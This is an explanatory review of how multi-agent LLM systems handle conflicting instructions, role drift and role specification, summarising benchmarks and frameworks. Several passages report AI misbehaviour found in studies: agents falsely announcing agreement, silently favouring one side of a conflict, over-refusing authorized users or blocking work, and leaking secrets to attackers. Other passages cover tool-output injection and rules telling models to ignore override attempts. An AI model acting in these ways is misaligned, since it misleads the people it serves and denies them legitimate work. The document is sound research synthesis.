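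Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, while GLM-5.3's fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. To test whether the conflict caused the drop, Yang and colleagues reran the conflicting tasks with four models after removing everyone except a user with top authority. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The competing requests don't explain the last two models' lower scores, and the conflicting tasks may have been harder for other reasons.

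Adding an official register of users and a procedure for resolving conflicts clearly helped only Qwen3-30B, which gained 7.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.8. The original prompt already stated who outranked whom, so role theory would predict little benefit from repeating it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost 6.7 points when the user with the most authority had a junior job title, although the prompt said that titles didn't matter. The other three models were unaffected.

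### What changes as users are added

As groups grew from 2 to 20 people, agents arranged fewer meetings successfully and took more turns. Much of the difficulty came from keeping track of separate people rather than from their incompatible schedules, since success rose by 15 to 32 points for each of the four models tested when a single organizer answered for everyone from the same calendars. In one failed case, Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, just after a required participant had ruled that time out because of system maintenance.

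Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected secrets less well when other users were present, while GPT-5.2 protected them better. Claude's privacy score fell by 20.2 points over a conversation with several users, but by only 6.6 when it faced the same attacker alone. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker and in none when other users were present. However, it served authorized users less well in a group (60.3%) than when each was alone (99.5%). The presence of unauthorized users seems to have made it refuse everyone more often.

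### Ranking the senders

The standard remedy for conflicting instructions is an instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024. It ranks the sources of instructions, usually with the system prompt first, then the developer (if separate), the user and finally the output of tools. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. Developers train models to do this. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues used such training to raise GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

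Models vary widely in how reliably they follow the ranking. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark* and found overall scores from 32.9% to 97.8%. The average was 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when a tool's output contained an instruction that the user hadn't authorized. GPT-5.4 scored above 97% on both. Conflicts with tool output have less to do with roles, because a web page or email has no authority over the agent.

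When the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average obedience rose from 78.3% to 93.2% on matched requests. This fits the prediction from the study of athletes that a rule about which demand comes first should recover much of the lost performance. It isn't a pure test, though, because the stronger wording also made the rule more emphatic and closed some loopholes.

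Rankings with many levels are harder to follow. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tagged instructions with up to 12 ranks, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 42.7% of tasks. To pass a task, a model must follow every winning instruction. The coding tasks have six of these on average, so a model that followed each one 87% of the time would pass about 43% of those tasks. But adding ranks and conflicts lowered accuracy even when the number of winning instructions stayed the same. More reasoning can help a good deal. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks without reasoning and 60.9% at high reasoning effort.

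### Why a ranking can't settle a dispute between equals

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines an instruction as active unless a conflicting one of higher rank overrides it, and a compliant reply must satisfy every active instruction. Suppose the planner tells the programmer to put the expenses program in one file, the reviewer tells it to use two files, and both instructions have the same rank. Neither overrides the other, so both are active, and no program can satisfy both. Following the ranking faithfully does not resolve this conflict.

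Conflicts between instructions of equal rank are likely in agent teams. Zhang and colleagues point out that existing hierarchies give equal rank to all messages of the same type. A framework may deliver both the planner's and the reviewer's messages as user messages. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the prompt includes a rule that the later instruction wins a tie. This makes the answer predictable, but it favors whichever agent writes last, and two agents that disagree could keep reversing each other. A developer could instead divide authority by subject, so that the planner decides the file layout and the reviewer decides whether the tests are sufficient.

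Without a tie-breaking rule, the instruction a model follows can depend on details unrelated to authority, such as the order of the instructions and whether they appear in the same message. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicts between a user's instruction and a saved note, both sent as user text. When the two were in the same message, models followed whichever came first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When they were in separate messages, the range was 23% to 63%.

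In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) tested conflicts between a user's saved preferences and a developer's written procedure, without specifying which took priority. In some cases, the procedure required an action the user had forbidden, such as changing a database without approval. Llama 3.3-70B took the forbidden action in 97% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%.

Pandey then added a sentence giving the procedure absolute priority, and GPT-OSS-20B's figure rose to 90%. The new ranking settled the conflict as intended but also removed a safety limit the user had set. A developer who writes such a rule to settle minor formatting disagreements might not expect it to remove safety limits.

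### Choosing a side without saying so

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five small models two opposing personas of equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. The models favored one persona in 45% of replies, compromised in 30%, answered separately for each persona in 23% and refused in 2%. About a third of the compromises still leaned toward one side. Half of all replies did not mention any tension between the personas, but the models raised the conflict 96% of the time when asked directly whether the two were compatible.

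Models disclosed the conflict even less often in the other two studies. Laddha and colleagues found that models flagged or hedged the conflict in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two instructions. Pandey found no disclosure in 89% of runs, though this probably overstates the problem. Most of those runs consisted of a single tool call with no text, so an agent that would have reported the conflict afterward may not have had the chance.

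### Conflict in agents and in people

In people, role conflict has almost no correlation with job performance (−0.07). To compare the agents' results with that figure, one can treat each task as passed or failed and assume that half the tasks contain a conflict:

| Test | Without conflict | With conflict | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, several users | 94.2% | 91.2% | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, several users | 94.2% | 86.8% | −0.13 |
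| Claude Haiku 4.5, several users | 86% | 62% | −0.27 |
| Average of 32 configurations, system prompt against user | 96.6% | 84.6% | −0.21 |

The best of these results is about the same as the human one, and the others are two to four times as large. The comparison is rough because the tasks with and without conflict weren't identical, and some of the gap in the multi-user tests had other causes.

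Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure conflict. The experiments compare directly contradictory instructions with instructions that don't conflict, whereas surveys compare workers who report somewhat different amounts of conflict. The agents' scores also depend on obeying the right sender, but a worker who quietly ignores one of two bosses may still get a good rating from the other.

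People can also resolve many conflicts before their work suffers by negotiating, delaying the decision or asking the two bosses to settle it, much as they do with unclear roles. But in the first multi-user test, the agent had to answer in a single turn, and it would usually have lost points for asking a question instead of doing the requested work.

Giving agents the option to ask might not be enough. In Pandey's study, models stopped to ask in only 82 runs (5.9%), and 79 of those were runs of GPT-OSS-20B. In the meeting test, agents could question participants for several turns, but some still settled too early on a time.

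Since models usually recognize a contradiction when asked about it, a developer could have the agent check its instructions for conflicts before starting work and refer any it finds to a person. Lee and colleagues asked only about personas that conflicted, so it isn't clear how often such a check would raise false alarms.

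## Agents that lose their role in long conversations

Role drift is a gradual departure from an assigned role over a long interaction. The agent does its job at first and later stops, although nobody has changed its instructions. A ChatDev reviewer that writes code in its first reply has overstepped its role but hasn't drifted. Studies from 2025 and 2026 describe agents playing customers that began to talk like sellers, and simulated students whose symptoms faded. But much of the change came within a few turns or at one stage of the task, and in the clearest case the software had stopped sending the agent its role prompt.

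Even a small, constant risk of failure per turn adds up, so a high failure rate in long conversations doesn't prove drift. Showing drift requires evidence that the risk rises from turn to turn among conversations where the agent hasn't yet failed.

### Role flipping in CAMEL

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) described an early form of the problem. GPT-3.5 agents worked in pairs. One agent played a user, such as a stock trader who wants a trading program, and gave instructions. The other played an assistant, such as a Python programmer, and carried them out. In some conversations, the assistant suddenly began giving the instructions and the user followed them.

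Li and colleagues added "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" to the assistant's prompt. They also required it to begin each reply with "Solution:" and end by asking for the next request. The user had to label its messages "Instruction:". The software ended the conversation if the assistant gave an instruction. The new prompts didn't eliminate role flipping, which is still on their list of the main problems in the conversations they generated.

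CAMEL advises against letting the assistant ask questions, because questions can cause the agents to swap roles. ChatDev later let its assistants ask questions on purpose, and its programs improved, so a brief role reversal can be useful.

The fixed labels make flips easy to count. *Under the Surface* (2024) counted a flip whenever the assistant wrote "Instruction:" or the user wrote "Solution:". This method misses cases where the assistant gives orders under the right label. Neither source shows that flips became more likely as conversations went on.

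### Customers that turn into sellers

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce, 2025) studied agents that take on the identity of the agent they are talking to. A customer agent negotiated with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each had its own tools and a private scoring rule, and could take up to 12 turns. The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer against three versions of the seller in more than 2,500 conversations. The customers used models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

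In one hotel booking, the customer agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) accepted a room at $140. After the hotel agent confirmed the booking, the customer agent repeated the confirmation as if it were the hotel and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

GPT-4o classified whether each completed conversation contained such a reversal, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 91% of 150 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the type of sale, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. When GPT-4o was the agent, its rate ranged from 17% for supplies to 58% for cars. Reasoning lowered the average rate only slightly, from 37.7% without it to about 33% at low, medium and high effort.

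Some of what a judge counts as echoing could be a change of style, since two negotiators can start to sound alike without either one changing sides. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between different models and found that partners moved toward each other's way of writing, though not equally. Other models shifted toward Claude Haiku's style, while GPT-4.1 nano easily shifted toward its partner's.

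Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations averaging 9.6 turns. If the risk were the same on every turn, the average start would be turn 5 or earlier, so the risk rose as conversations went on. But deals also close near the end, when the seller confirms the terms and thanks the customer. A customer agent may copy that message because the sale is closing, not because the conversation is long. Adding several turns of small talk before the negotiation would distinguish between the two explanations.

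Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing undermines the customer's interests, but their examples are mixed. The hotel customer had already agreed on a price. In a car sale, the seller asked $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer replied like a dealer, offering to "include" the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the seller accepted, which saved the customer $1,000.

Stronger prompts reduced echoing in some models, but not the worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% even when its prompt stated that it represented only the customer and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. Requiring agents to fill in a "role" field before each message worked better, reducing echoing to 9%. That test excluded the Gemini models, which don't support this format with tools, so the 9% isn't comparable with the rates above 60%.

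### Confusion about who said what

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) also found echoing with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. A client agent with a detailed persona, such as an anxious student with a legal problem, talked to an advising agent. Human annotators found echoing in 57% to 82% of conversations when the client was GPT-4o-mini, and in 9% to 41% when it was DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen-Plus.

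The researchers then changed only how the software presented the history. Before each turn, it labeled every earlier message SELF or PARTNER from the point of view of the agent about to reply. The annotators found no echoing in these conversations, though an automated judge flagged 3% to 24% of them.

The relabeled history contains the same messages in the same order, so conversation length can't explain the difference. The agents had probably lost track of which words were their own. That confusion may explain less of the Salesforce result, because each agent there already kept its own version of the history.

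Relabeling had a much smaller effect on drift itself. Luo and Laban periodically asked the client about its worries, feelings and motives, and measured how far its answers had moved from those it gave before the conversation. The new labels reduced this movement by a small to moderate amount, but made no reliable difference to DeepSeek's answers about motives.

### The "Agent Drift" simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives figures for much longer runs, including a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions rather than observations of actual agents. The paper's discussion could mislead readers on this point because it refers to "our data" and to observation windows of 18 months.

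The Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable:

ASI = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

*C* is the consistency of the agents' responses, *T* is their use of tools, *I* is the coordination between them, and *B* combines message length, errors and how often a person has to step in. Each is the average of three measures.

Only one of the 12 components concerns roles. It measures how closely each agent's identity predicts the type of task it handles, and its weight is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. If agents stopped specializing altogether and the other components stayed perfect, the index would fall from 1 to 0.917. The median of 73 uses a threshold of 0.85, so a complete loss of roles would not by itself count as drift.

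The figure of 73 also follows from how fast the simulated agents decline. Early in a run, the index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions. At that rate, a workflow that starts at 0.94, like those in the simulation's control group, falls below 0.85 after about 56 interactions, and one that starts at 1 does so after about 94.

Drifting workflows succeeded at 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed three times as many human interventions. The difference in interventions is partly circular, because the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures of drift. Rath also simulated remedies, such as restarting unstable agents and adding examples of their early behavior to the prompt. These remedies are reasonable, but the projected reductions in drift of 52% to 82% aren't evidence that they work.

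### What could make an agent lose its role

Four explanations are plausible, and they predict different things:

| Possible cause | What should make it worse | What should repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Later text outweighs the role prompt | A longer history of any kind | Restating the role next to the latest message |
| The model's training favors being a helpful assistant | A role unlike an assistant's, such as customer | More training, or changing the model's activations |
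| The role prompt is missing from the input | Software that trims or drops it | Putting it back |
| The history doesn't make clear who said what | Confusing speaker labels | Clearer labels |

An agent may lose its role because later text outweighs the role prompt or because the prompt is missing from the model's input. Restating the role midway would help in either case, so researchers first have to check the input to tell which happened. If the prompt is still there and restating it doesn't restore the behavior, later text outweighing the prompt isn't the whole explanation.

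Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, made that check after a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else following a series of automatic status checks. The cause was a bug that made the software send the role prompt only on the first turn of a session, while keeping the conversation history. The first theory had been that the repeated status checks had worn the persona away.

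The failure never occurred in 46 tests that included the prompt on every turn, but it occurred in 37 of 40 that included it only on the first. It occurred no more often after fifteen status checks than after one. Restoring the prompt fixed all 10 sessions in which the researcher tried it. When the agent talked with a person instead of receiving status checks, it remained Paul in all 20 tests even without the prompt, so the conversation history can sustain a role for a while.

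Length alone isn't a good explanation for role loss in coding agents either. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied the history at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language. A model would typically reply that it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length, but might choose Python after a real session. On a four-point scale (0 to 3) of how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after a real session than after filler.

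The difference often appeared at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily. It also remained after compaction, in which software summarizes the history to save space. But having a favorite language doesn't conflict with a programmer's duties. When the models continued the same coding task, those with the real history used their tools more accurately because they still had the task's details. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift in the activations of three open-weight models and found it mostly in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while activations stayed stable in coding conversations.

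The evidence that training causes agents to lose their role comes from agents that play people. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied models that stand in for users when developers test other agents. These simulated users tend to be too cooperative and seldom give up in frustration. The paper identified a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to the user's role. This direction points away from most helpful-assistant traits, and the signal along it weakens as a conversation proceeds. The weakening is consistent with a return to trained habits, but the content of the conversation changes over the same turns and could also explain it. Repeating the measurement on a model without assistant training would be a better test.

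In the Salesforce study, customers echoed more than sellers, which also fits. But the sellers ran on only three models, which the researchers had chosen partly because those models rarely echoed. Using every model equally often in both roles would make the comparison fair.

### Restating the role midway

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran the restatement test with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54, without seeing the role prompt.

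Some students got a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, and others got the entire role description again. In another version, a separate model compared the student's latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a correction, such as an instruction to show more of a symptom that had faded.

| Intervention | Median fall in symptom score | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|
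| None | 21.0 | |
| Short reminder | 15.2 to 15.5 | 22% to 27% |
| Full role description | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
| Targeted correction | 6.9 | 87% |

Every intervention helped, but none stopped the decline. The last column leaves out the large change before turn 8. Without any intervention, the average score fell by about 20 points, about 8 of them before the first reminder could have had any effect.

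The score rose by only 0.8 points on average after a full restatement of the role prompt, and it fell by 5.2 in the intervals without one. If the only problem had been that later text outweighed the prompt, a fresh copy should have brought the score back to its starting level, so the result suggests another cause as well. However, the test was weaker than it looks, because each rating covered two of the student's replies and the software deleted the restatement after the first.

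Some of the decline may not be drift, because a student who has already described losing a notebook and daydreaming in class has less to report by turn 28, and the raters saw only the latest four turns. Targeted correction also had an unfair advantage. The model writing it worked from the same 18 ratings that made up the final score, so it could coach the student on what the raters would look for.

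*Drift No More?* (2025) describes a complete recovery. A small Llama model began to exceed a word limit as the user made conflicting requests about style, but it complied again as soon as a reminder restated the limit at turn 4. Because the user's requests competed with the original rule, the example is closer to a conflict between instructions than to an agent losing its role.

### Catching and repairing drift during a run

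Leins and colleagues found that monitoring an agent to time its reminders worked no better overall than sending three reminders on a fixed schedule. The monitoring software sent a reminder only when the score had moved by a set amount, and it usually sent more than three.

The effect of a reminder depends heavily on its form. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried adding the role description to the end of the agent's own earlier messages. The agents treated it as part of their normal style and began writing "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction" to the other side. Ding and colleagues instead inserted a short exchange in which a user reminds the model of its identity and demonstrates the expected kind of answer. One exchange restored the assistant-like manner in nearly every model they measured. Tests with placebo exchanges suggested that part of the benefit comes from the interruption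 itself, regardless of its content.

Developers also need a reliable way to detect the problem. Asking the agent who it is can mislead them, because earlier research that Leins and colleagues cite found models that described their persona correctly after they had stopped acting on it. Watching for odd behavior can fail too. In 18 sessions, the confused Paul agent appeared to return to normal after a user contradicted it, but when asked, it identified itself as Paul in only one of them. In a comparison group that had kept the role prompt, all 17 agents identified themselves as Paul.

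A monitor for a working team should therefore check whether agents still perform their duties, such as whether the reviewer still rejects bad code. It should also check the agents' raw output. Fraile Navarro found that the old delivery software would have silently dropped 9 of the 37 failed replies and removed a telltale code from another 19. Developers could also try the activation steering that reduced overstepping in ChatDev.

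### Losing a role or renegotiating it

People's roles also change over time, but Jackson and Schuler found that roles tend to become slightly clearer with tenure. When people swap duties, they generally know the old arrangement and can object to the new one.

The echoing agents show little sign of such a bargain. In one Salesforce run, a customer agent referred to itself as a customer in its reasoning but then wrote a supplier's offer for 100,000 battery cells at $3.20 each. Other agents rarely mentioned their roles in their reasoning. A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, but none of the published examples resembles a decision to switch roles.

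Role theory is more useful for describing what the partner does, since the partner is one of the agent's role senders. CAMEL's user obeyed the assistant that had begun giving orders, and the car seller answered its customer's dealer-like offer with "Perfect!" In both cases the partner confirmed the wrong role. This implies that an objection from the partner should restore the right role. For Paul, an objection brought back ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions, but that agent no longer had its role prompt. Nobody has reported the same test with a customer agent that still has its prompt.

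Two of the possible causes also have names in the theory. A missing prompt is role ambiguity, and a customer role that clashes with a model's trained helpfulness is person–role conflict. Neither explains why an agent would keep to its role for seven turns and abandon it on the eighth, since its prompt and training are the same throughout.

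## How roles are specified in practice

Frameworks for building agent teams usually require developers to describe an agent's purpose or persona. The frameworks seldom have separate fields for what the agent must leave to others, whose decision stands when two agents disagree, or what counts as finished work. Developers can add this information in free text, but they have to think of it themselves. In tests, personas did little to improve accuracy, and dividing work clearly among agents reduced duplication and clashes.

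### What four frameworks require

CrewAI runs a team of agents through a list of tasks. CrewAI's *Agents* lists three required fields for each agent: a role such as "Research Analyst", a goal, and a backstory that supplies context and personality. An agent has no tools by default, can't delegate work unless the developer allows it, and must give its best answer after 20 iterations.

Much of what a manager would put in a job description is specified in the task rather than in the agent's role. According to CrewAI's *Tasks*, every task needs a description and an expected output, but naming the responsible agent is optional. In a hierarchical crew, the framework assigns tasks according to the agents' roles and expertise, so work can go to the wrong agent if a role is vague.

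*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), which simulates a software company, relies more on procedure. It gives each of its five roles a name, a profile, a goal and constraints, and adds a standard operating procedure, a fixed sequence of steps that each produce a specified document. The product manager writes the requirements, and the architect turns them into a list of files, data structures and interfaces. The project manager hands out tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the quality assurance engineer writes tests. Agents post their documents to a shared pool and subscribe to the kinds they need. An agent starts only when everything it depends on has arrived, so the procedure determines when each agent acts and what it must pass to the next.

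OpenAI's *Agent definitions* describes how roles are set in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for programmers. A single free-text field called "instructions" holds the agent's job, constraints and style. Other fields cover its tools, its output format and the agents it can hand over to. The SDK presents each possible handoff to the model as a tool, such as "transfer_to_refund_agent", and calling that tool gives the other agent control of the conversation.

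OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to decide first which agent owns the final answer to the user. After a handoff, the specialist owns it. If a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool, the manager still owns the answer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can delegate tasks to helpers called subagents. A developer defines each subagent in a text file. The only required fields are a name and a description of when to delegate to it, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The body of the file becomes the subagent's system prompt. Optional fields limit its tools, permissions and number of turns, or give it a separate copy of the code.

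| | CrewAI | MetaGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Role, goal and task description | Profile and goal | Instructions | Description and system prompt |
| Limits | Tools (none by default) | Constraints and tools for each role | Instructions and tools | Tools (all available ones by default) and permissions |
| Authority | Permission to delegate | Order of the procedure | Choice of who owns the reply | No separate field |
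| Output | Required for each task | A set document for each role | Optional format | No separate field |
| Stopping rule | Limits on iterations and time | End of the procedure | No separate field | Optional limit on turns |
| What the next agent gets | Results of earlier tasks | Documents it subscribes to | The whole conversation by default | A request from the main agent |

### What the fields leave out

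A limit on turns ends a run but doesn't define finished work. CrewAI's expected output comes closer, though it describes one task rather than the whole job. None of the four frameworks has a separate field for duties that belong to another agent, or for whom to ask when instructions are unclear. Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every subagent, even if the developer lists it, so a subagent with an unclear role has to guess or report the problem back.

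The effect of leaving a field empty also varies by system. If a developer defines a reviewer without mentioning tools, Claude Code gives the reviewer every tool available to subagents, including those for editing files, so it could overstep by rewriting the code. CrewAI gives it no tools, so it can't open the files it should review, which is a role conflict.

A limit that the developer wrote may still have no effect. Anthropic warns that Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognize, without reporting an error. A developer who misspells "disallowedTools" may believe that the role is enforced when it exists only in the prompt, unless they check the debug log. A subagent with reading tools and Bash can also change files through shell commands unless another permission rule stops it, although Anthropic describes such a subagent as unable to edit or write files.

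Separate fields can also contradict each other. CrewAI's *Crafting Effective Agents* gives the example of a task whose description calls for an analysis of customer feedback while its expected output is a marketing plan. This is intra-sender conflict, since both demands come from the developer.

Job titles are a poor guide to an agent's duties. The first sample subagent in Anthropic's instructions is a read-only code improver that must provide an improved version of the code for every issue it finds, whereas ChatDev's reviewer overstepped its role by doing much the same thing.

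### Does a persona make answers more accurate?

Zheng, Pei and Logeswaran (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested personas in system prompts on 2,410 factual questions with four model families. Adding a persona didn't improve accuracy. Picking the best persona for each question in hindsight improved it considerably, but automatic methods for choosing one in advance often did no better than random selection.

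Chance alone could produce that pattern. If each of ten personas had an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time, even though none was better than the others.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question with no role, with a one-line expert role such as "You are an expert economist", and with fuller role prompts from a collection of 38. Software chose the fuller prompts either by their similarity to the question or by having a second model pick from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded each answer from 1 to 5 on several aspects of quality, without being shown which prompt had produced it.

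| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 |
| One-line expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 |
| Fuller role, chosen by similarity | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 |
| Fuller role, chosen by a model | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 |

Roles made the answers seem more expert but less clear, and didn't make them more accurate. With the one-line role, depth rose about as much as clarity fell. The best of the fuller roles raised depth by another 0.10 and lowered clarity by another 0.17.

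The fuller role chosen by a model had a slightly higher overall score than no role on requests for advice (4.403 against 4.376), but a lower score on requests for explanations (4.319 against 4.435). A patient who asks about chest pain may benefit from a doctor's caution, but a role mostly adds jargon to an explanation of how interest rates affect inflation.

A single model assigned the accuracy scores without comparing the answers with known correct ones. The fuller roles also led to longer answers, which a model can rate as more expert. Zheng and colleagues' factual questions are better evidence on accuracy, and the results of the two experiments are consistent. Both used models that are now old, so the effect could be different in current ones.

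CrewAI claims that agents perform significantly better in specialized roles than in general ones, but gives no data. Its example replaces "Writer" with a technical blog writer who explains complex AI concepts to non-technical audiences. The new role adds the subject and the audience, which any writer would need to know. A fairer test would put both details in the task description and compare the two titles. CrewAI also recommends spending 80% of the effort on designing tasks and 20% on defining agents. This advice fits the persona results better than its claim about specialized roles does.

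### Titles, stages and boundaries

Persona experiments can't show whether dividing work between agents helps, because they test a single model, which has no other agent's work to duplicate. The boundaries between agents' roles need to be tested separately.

In the experiments described earlier, assigning coding subtasks in advance clearly helped the teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues' role instructions reduced duplicated work but did not improve first answers, and TeamBench's enforced permissions had no clear effect on success.

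Hong and colleagues added roles to MetaGPT one at a time and tested each version on two tasks. They rated the code from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections a person had to make.

| Roles | Code rating | Human corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer only | 1.0 | 10 | $0.915 |
| Engineer and product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.059 |
| Engineer, product manager and architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.204 |
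| Engineer, product manager and project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.251 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.385 |

The full team did much better and cost about 51% more. But each new role also added a stage of work and a document for the engineer to use. A single agent that had to write the requirements, design and task list before coding might have improved as much. The table covers only two tasks, which is too few to tell, and it provides no evidence that the role titles themselves helped.

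### A researcher, a writer and a checker

Suppose three agents have to write a short report on heat pump sales, and the developer gives each a one-line role:

- Researcher: Find reliable sources and the key figures.
- Writer: Write a clear report with figures from the sources.
- Checker: Make sure the report is accurate and reads well.

CrewAI's sample crew of a researcher, a writer and an editor has a similar overlap, since the researcher must gather accurate information and the editor must ensure that the content is accurate. Each line sounds reasonable alone. The problems appear when the developer lists the duties and marks which agents would probably claim them:

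| Duty | Researcher | Writer | Checker | Claimed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose sources | yes | | | One agent |
| Extract figures | yes | yes | | Two agents |
| Settle conflicting figures | | | | Nobody |
| Check citations | | | yes | One agent |
| Edit text | | yes | yes | Two agents |
| Declare the work finished | | | | Nobody |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, the checker's duty to ensure accuracy could include settling conflicting figures, but the checker may never learn of a conflict if only one figure appears in the report.

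Suppose one source reports 48,000 sales this year and another reports 61,000 because it also counts office buildings. The researcher passes both figures to the writer, who opens the sources again, repeating the researcher's work, and uses 61,000. The checker finds that number in the cited source and accepts it, then rewrites two paragraphs for style. The writer changes them back, and the two keep reversing each other's edits until the run reaches its turn limit. Each agent has done roughly what its instructions required, but the report compares a figure that includes offices with last year's figure for homes only.

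A better specification gives every duty one owner:

- Researcher: Choose the sources. Put every figure in a table with its source and what it counts. When sources disagree, decide which figure to use and record the reason. Don't draft text.
- Writer: Write and edit the report, and make all changes to its text. Take figures only from the researcher's table, and ask the researcher for any that are missing.
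- Checker: Compare every citation with its source. Send problems with figures to the researcher and problems with the text to the writer, and don't rewrite anything. Declare the report finished when every citation matches its source. After two rounds, stop and list any remaining problems for the user.

The researcher settles conflicting figures because it has read both sources and can compare what their figures measure. If the checker chose the figure, it would later have to check its own choice. The two-round limit prevents an overcautious checker from blocking the report indefinitely, as the Reviewer did in Yang and colleagues' agent team.

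The permissions have to match the duties. The checker needs to open the sources but shouldn't be able to edit the report.

### What a responsibility matrix adds

Project managers use a similar table called a responsibility assignment matrix. Its rows are pieces of work and its columns are people or roles. The RACI chart is one version, with an R for whoever does the work, an A for whoever answers for the result, a C for anyone consulted, and an I for anyone informed. The usual rule is that each row has exactly one A.

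For the new heat pump team, the matrix could look like this:

| Duty | Researcher | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose sources | A, R | I | I |
| Extract figures | A, R | I | I |
| Settle conflicting figures | A, R | I | I |
| Check citations | I | I | A, R |
| Edit text | C | A, R | C |
| Declare the work finished | I | I | A, R |

A row without an A is a responsibility gap, and a row with two can lead to duplicated work or a dispute. The developer can spot both problems before running the team. The letters also show which agents can only advise on a task and which control it. For example, the checker has a C for editing, so it can comment on the text but not rewrite it.

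The matrix can't reveal a duty that nobody listed. If the developer forgot to include the requirement that every figure cover the same year, the matrix would still look complete. It also doesn't show how good the work has to be or whether an agent has the right tools.

There is little direct evidence that the matrix helps people or agents. Jackson and Schuler found that formal written rules were associated with less role ambiguity, which is consistent with a benefit, but their evidence comes mostly from surveys and concerns written rules in general. Mieczkowski and colleagues' results support giving each subtask one owner, but the teams they studied didn't use a matrix.

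An experiment could have developers write role prompts for the same project with or without first filling in a matrix, then compare how many duties have no owner and how often the agent teams fail. A separate test could show the finished matrix to some teams of agents and not others. The matrix may help the developer more than the agents, because it lets the developer find gaps before they end up in the agents' prompts.

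### Splitting work by the information it needs

Even with clear ownership, the heat pump team divides its work by job title. In Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, Cara Phillips argues that developers should usually divide work by context instead, meaning the information an agent needs to do a task.

An agent that has just written a feature still has in its context what it tried and why it made each choice. A separate tester or reviewer gets this information only through messages, which leave some of it out. Phillips therefore recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write its tests. In an Anthropic experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic also found that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It doesn't publish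 the data behind either finding.

Under this approach, separate agents make sense when they need to share little information. Two agents can research different markets, or build two parts of a program that communicate in an agreed way. An agent that looks up a customer's order can read more than 2,000 tokens of history and return the 50 to 100 that matter.

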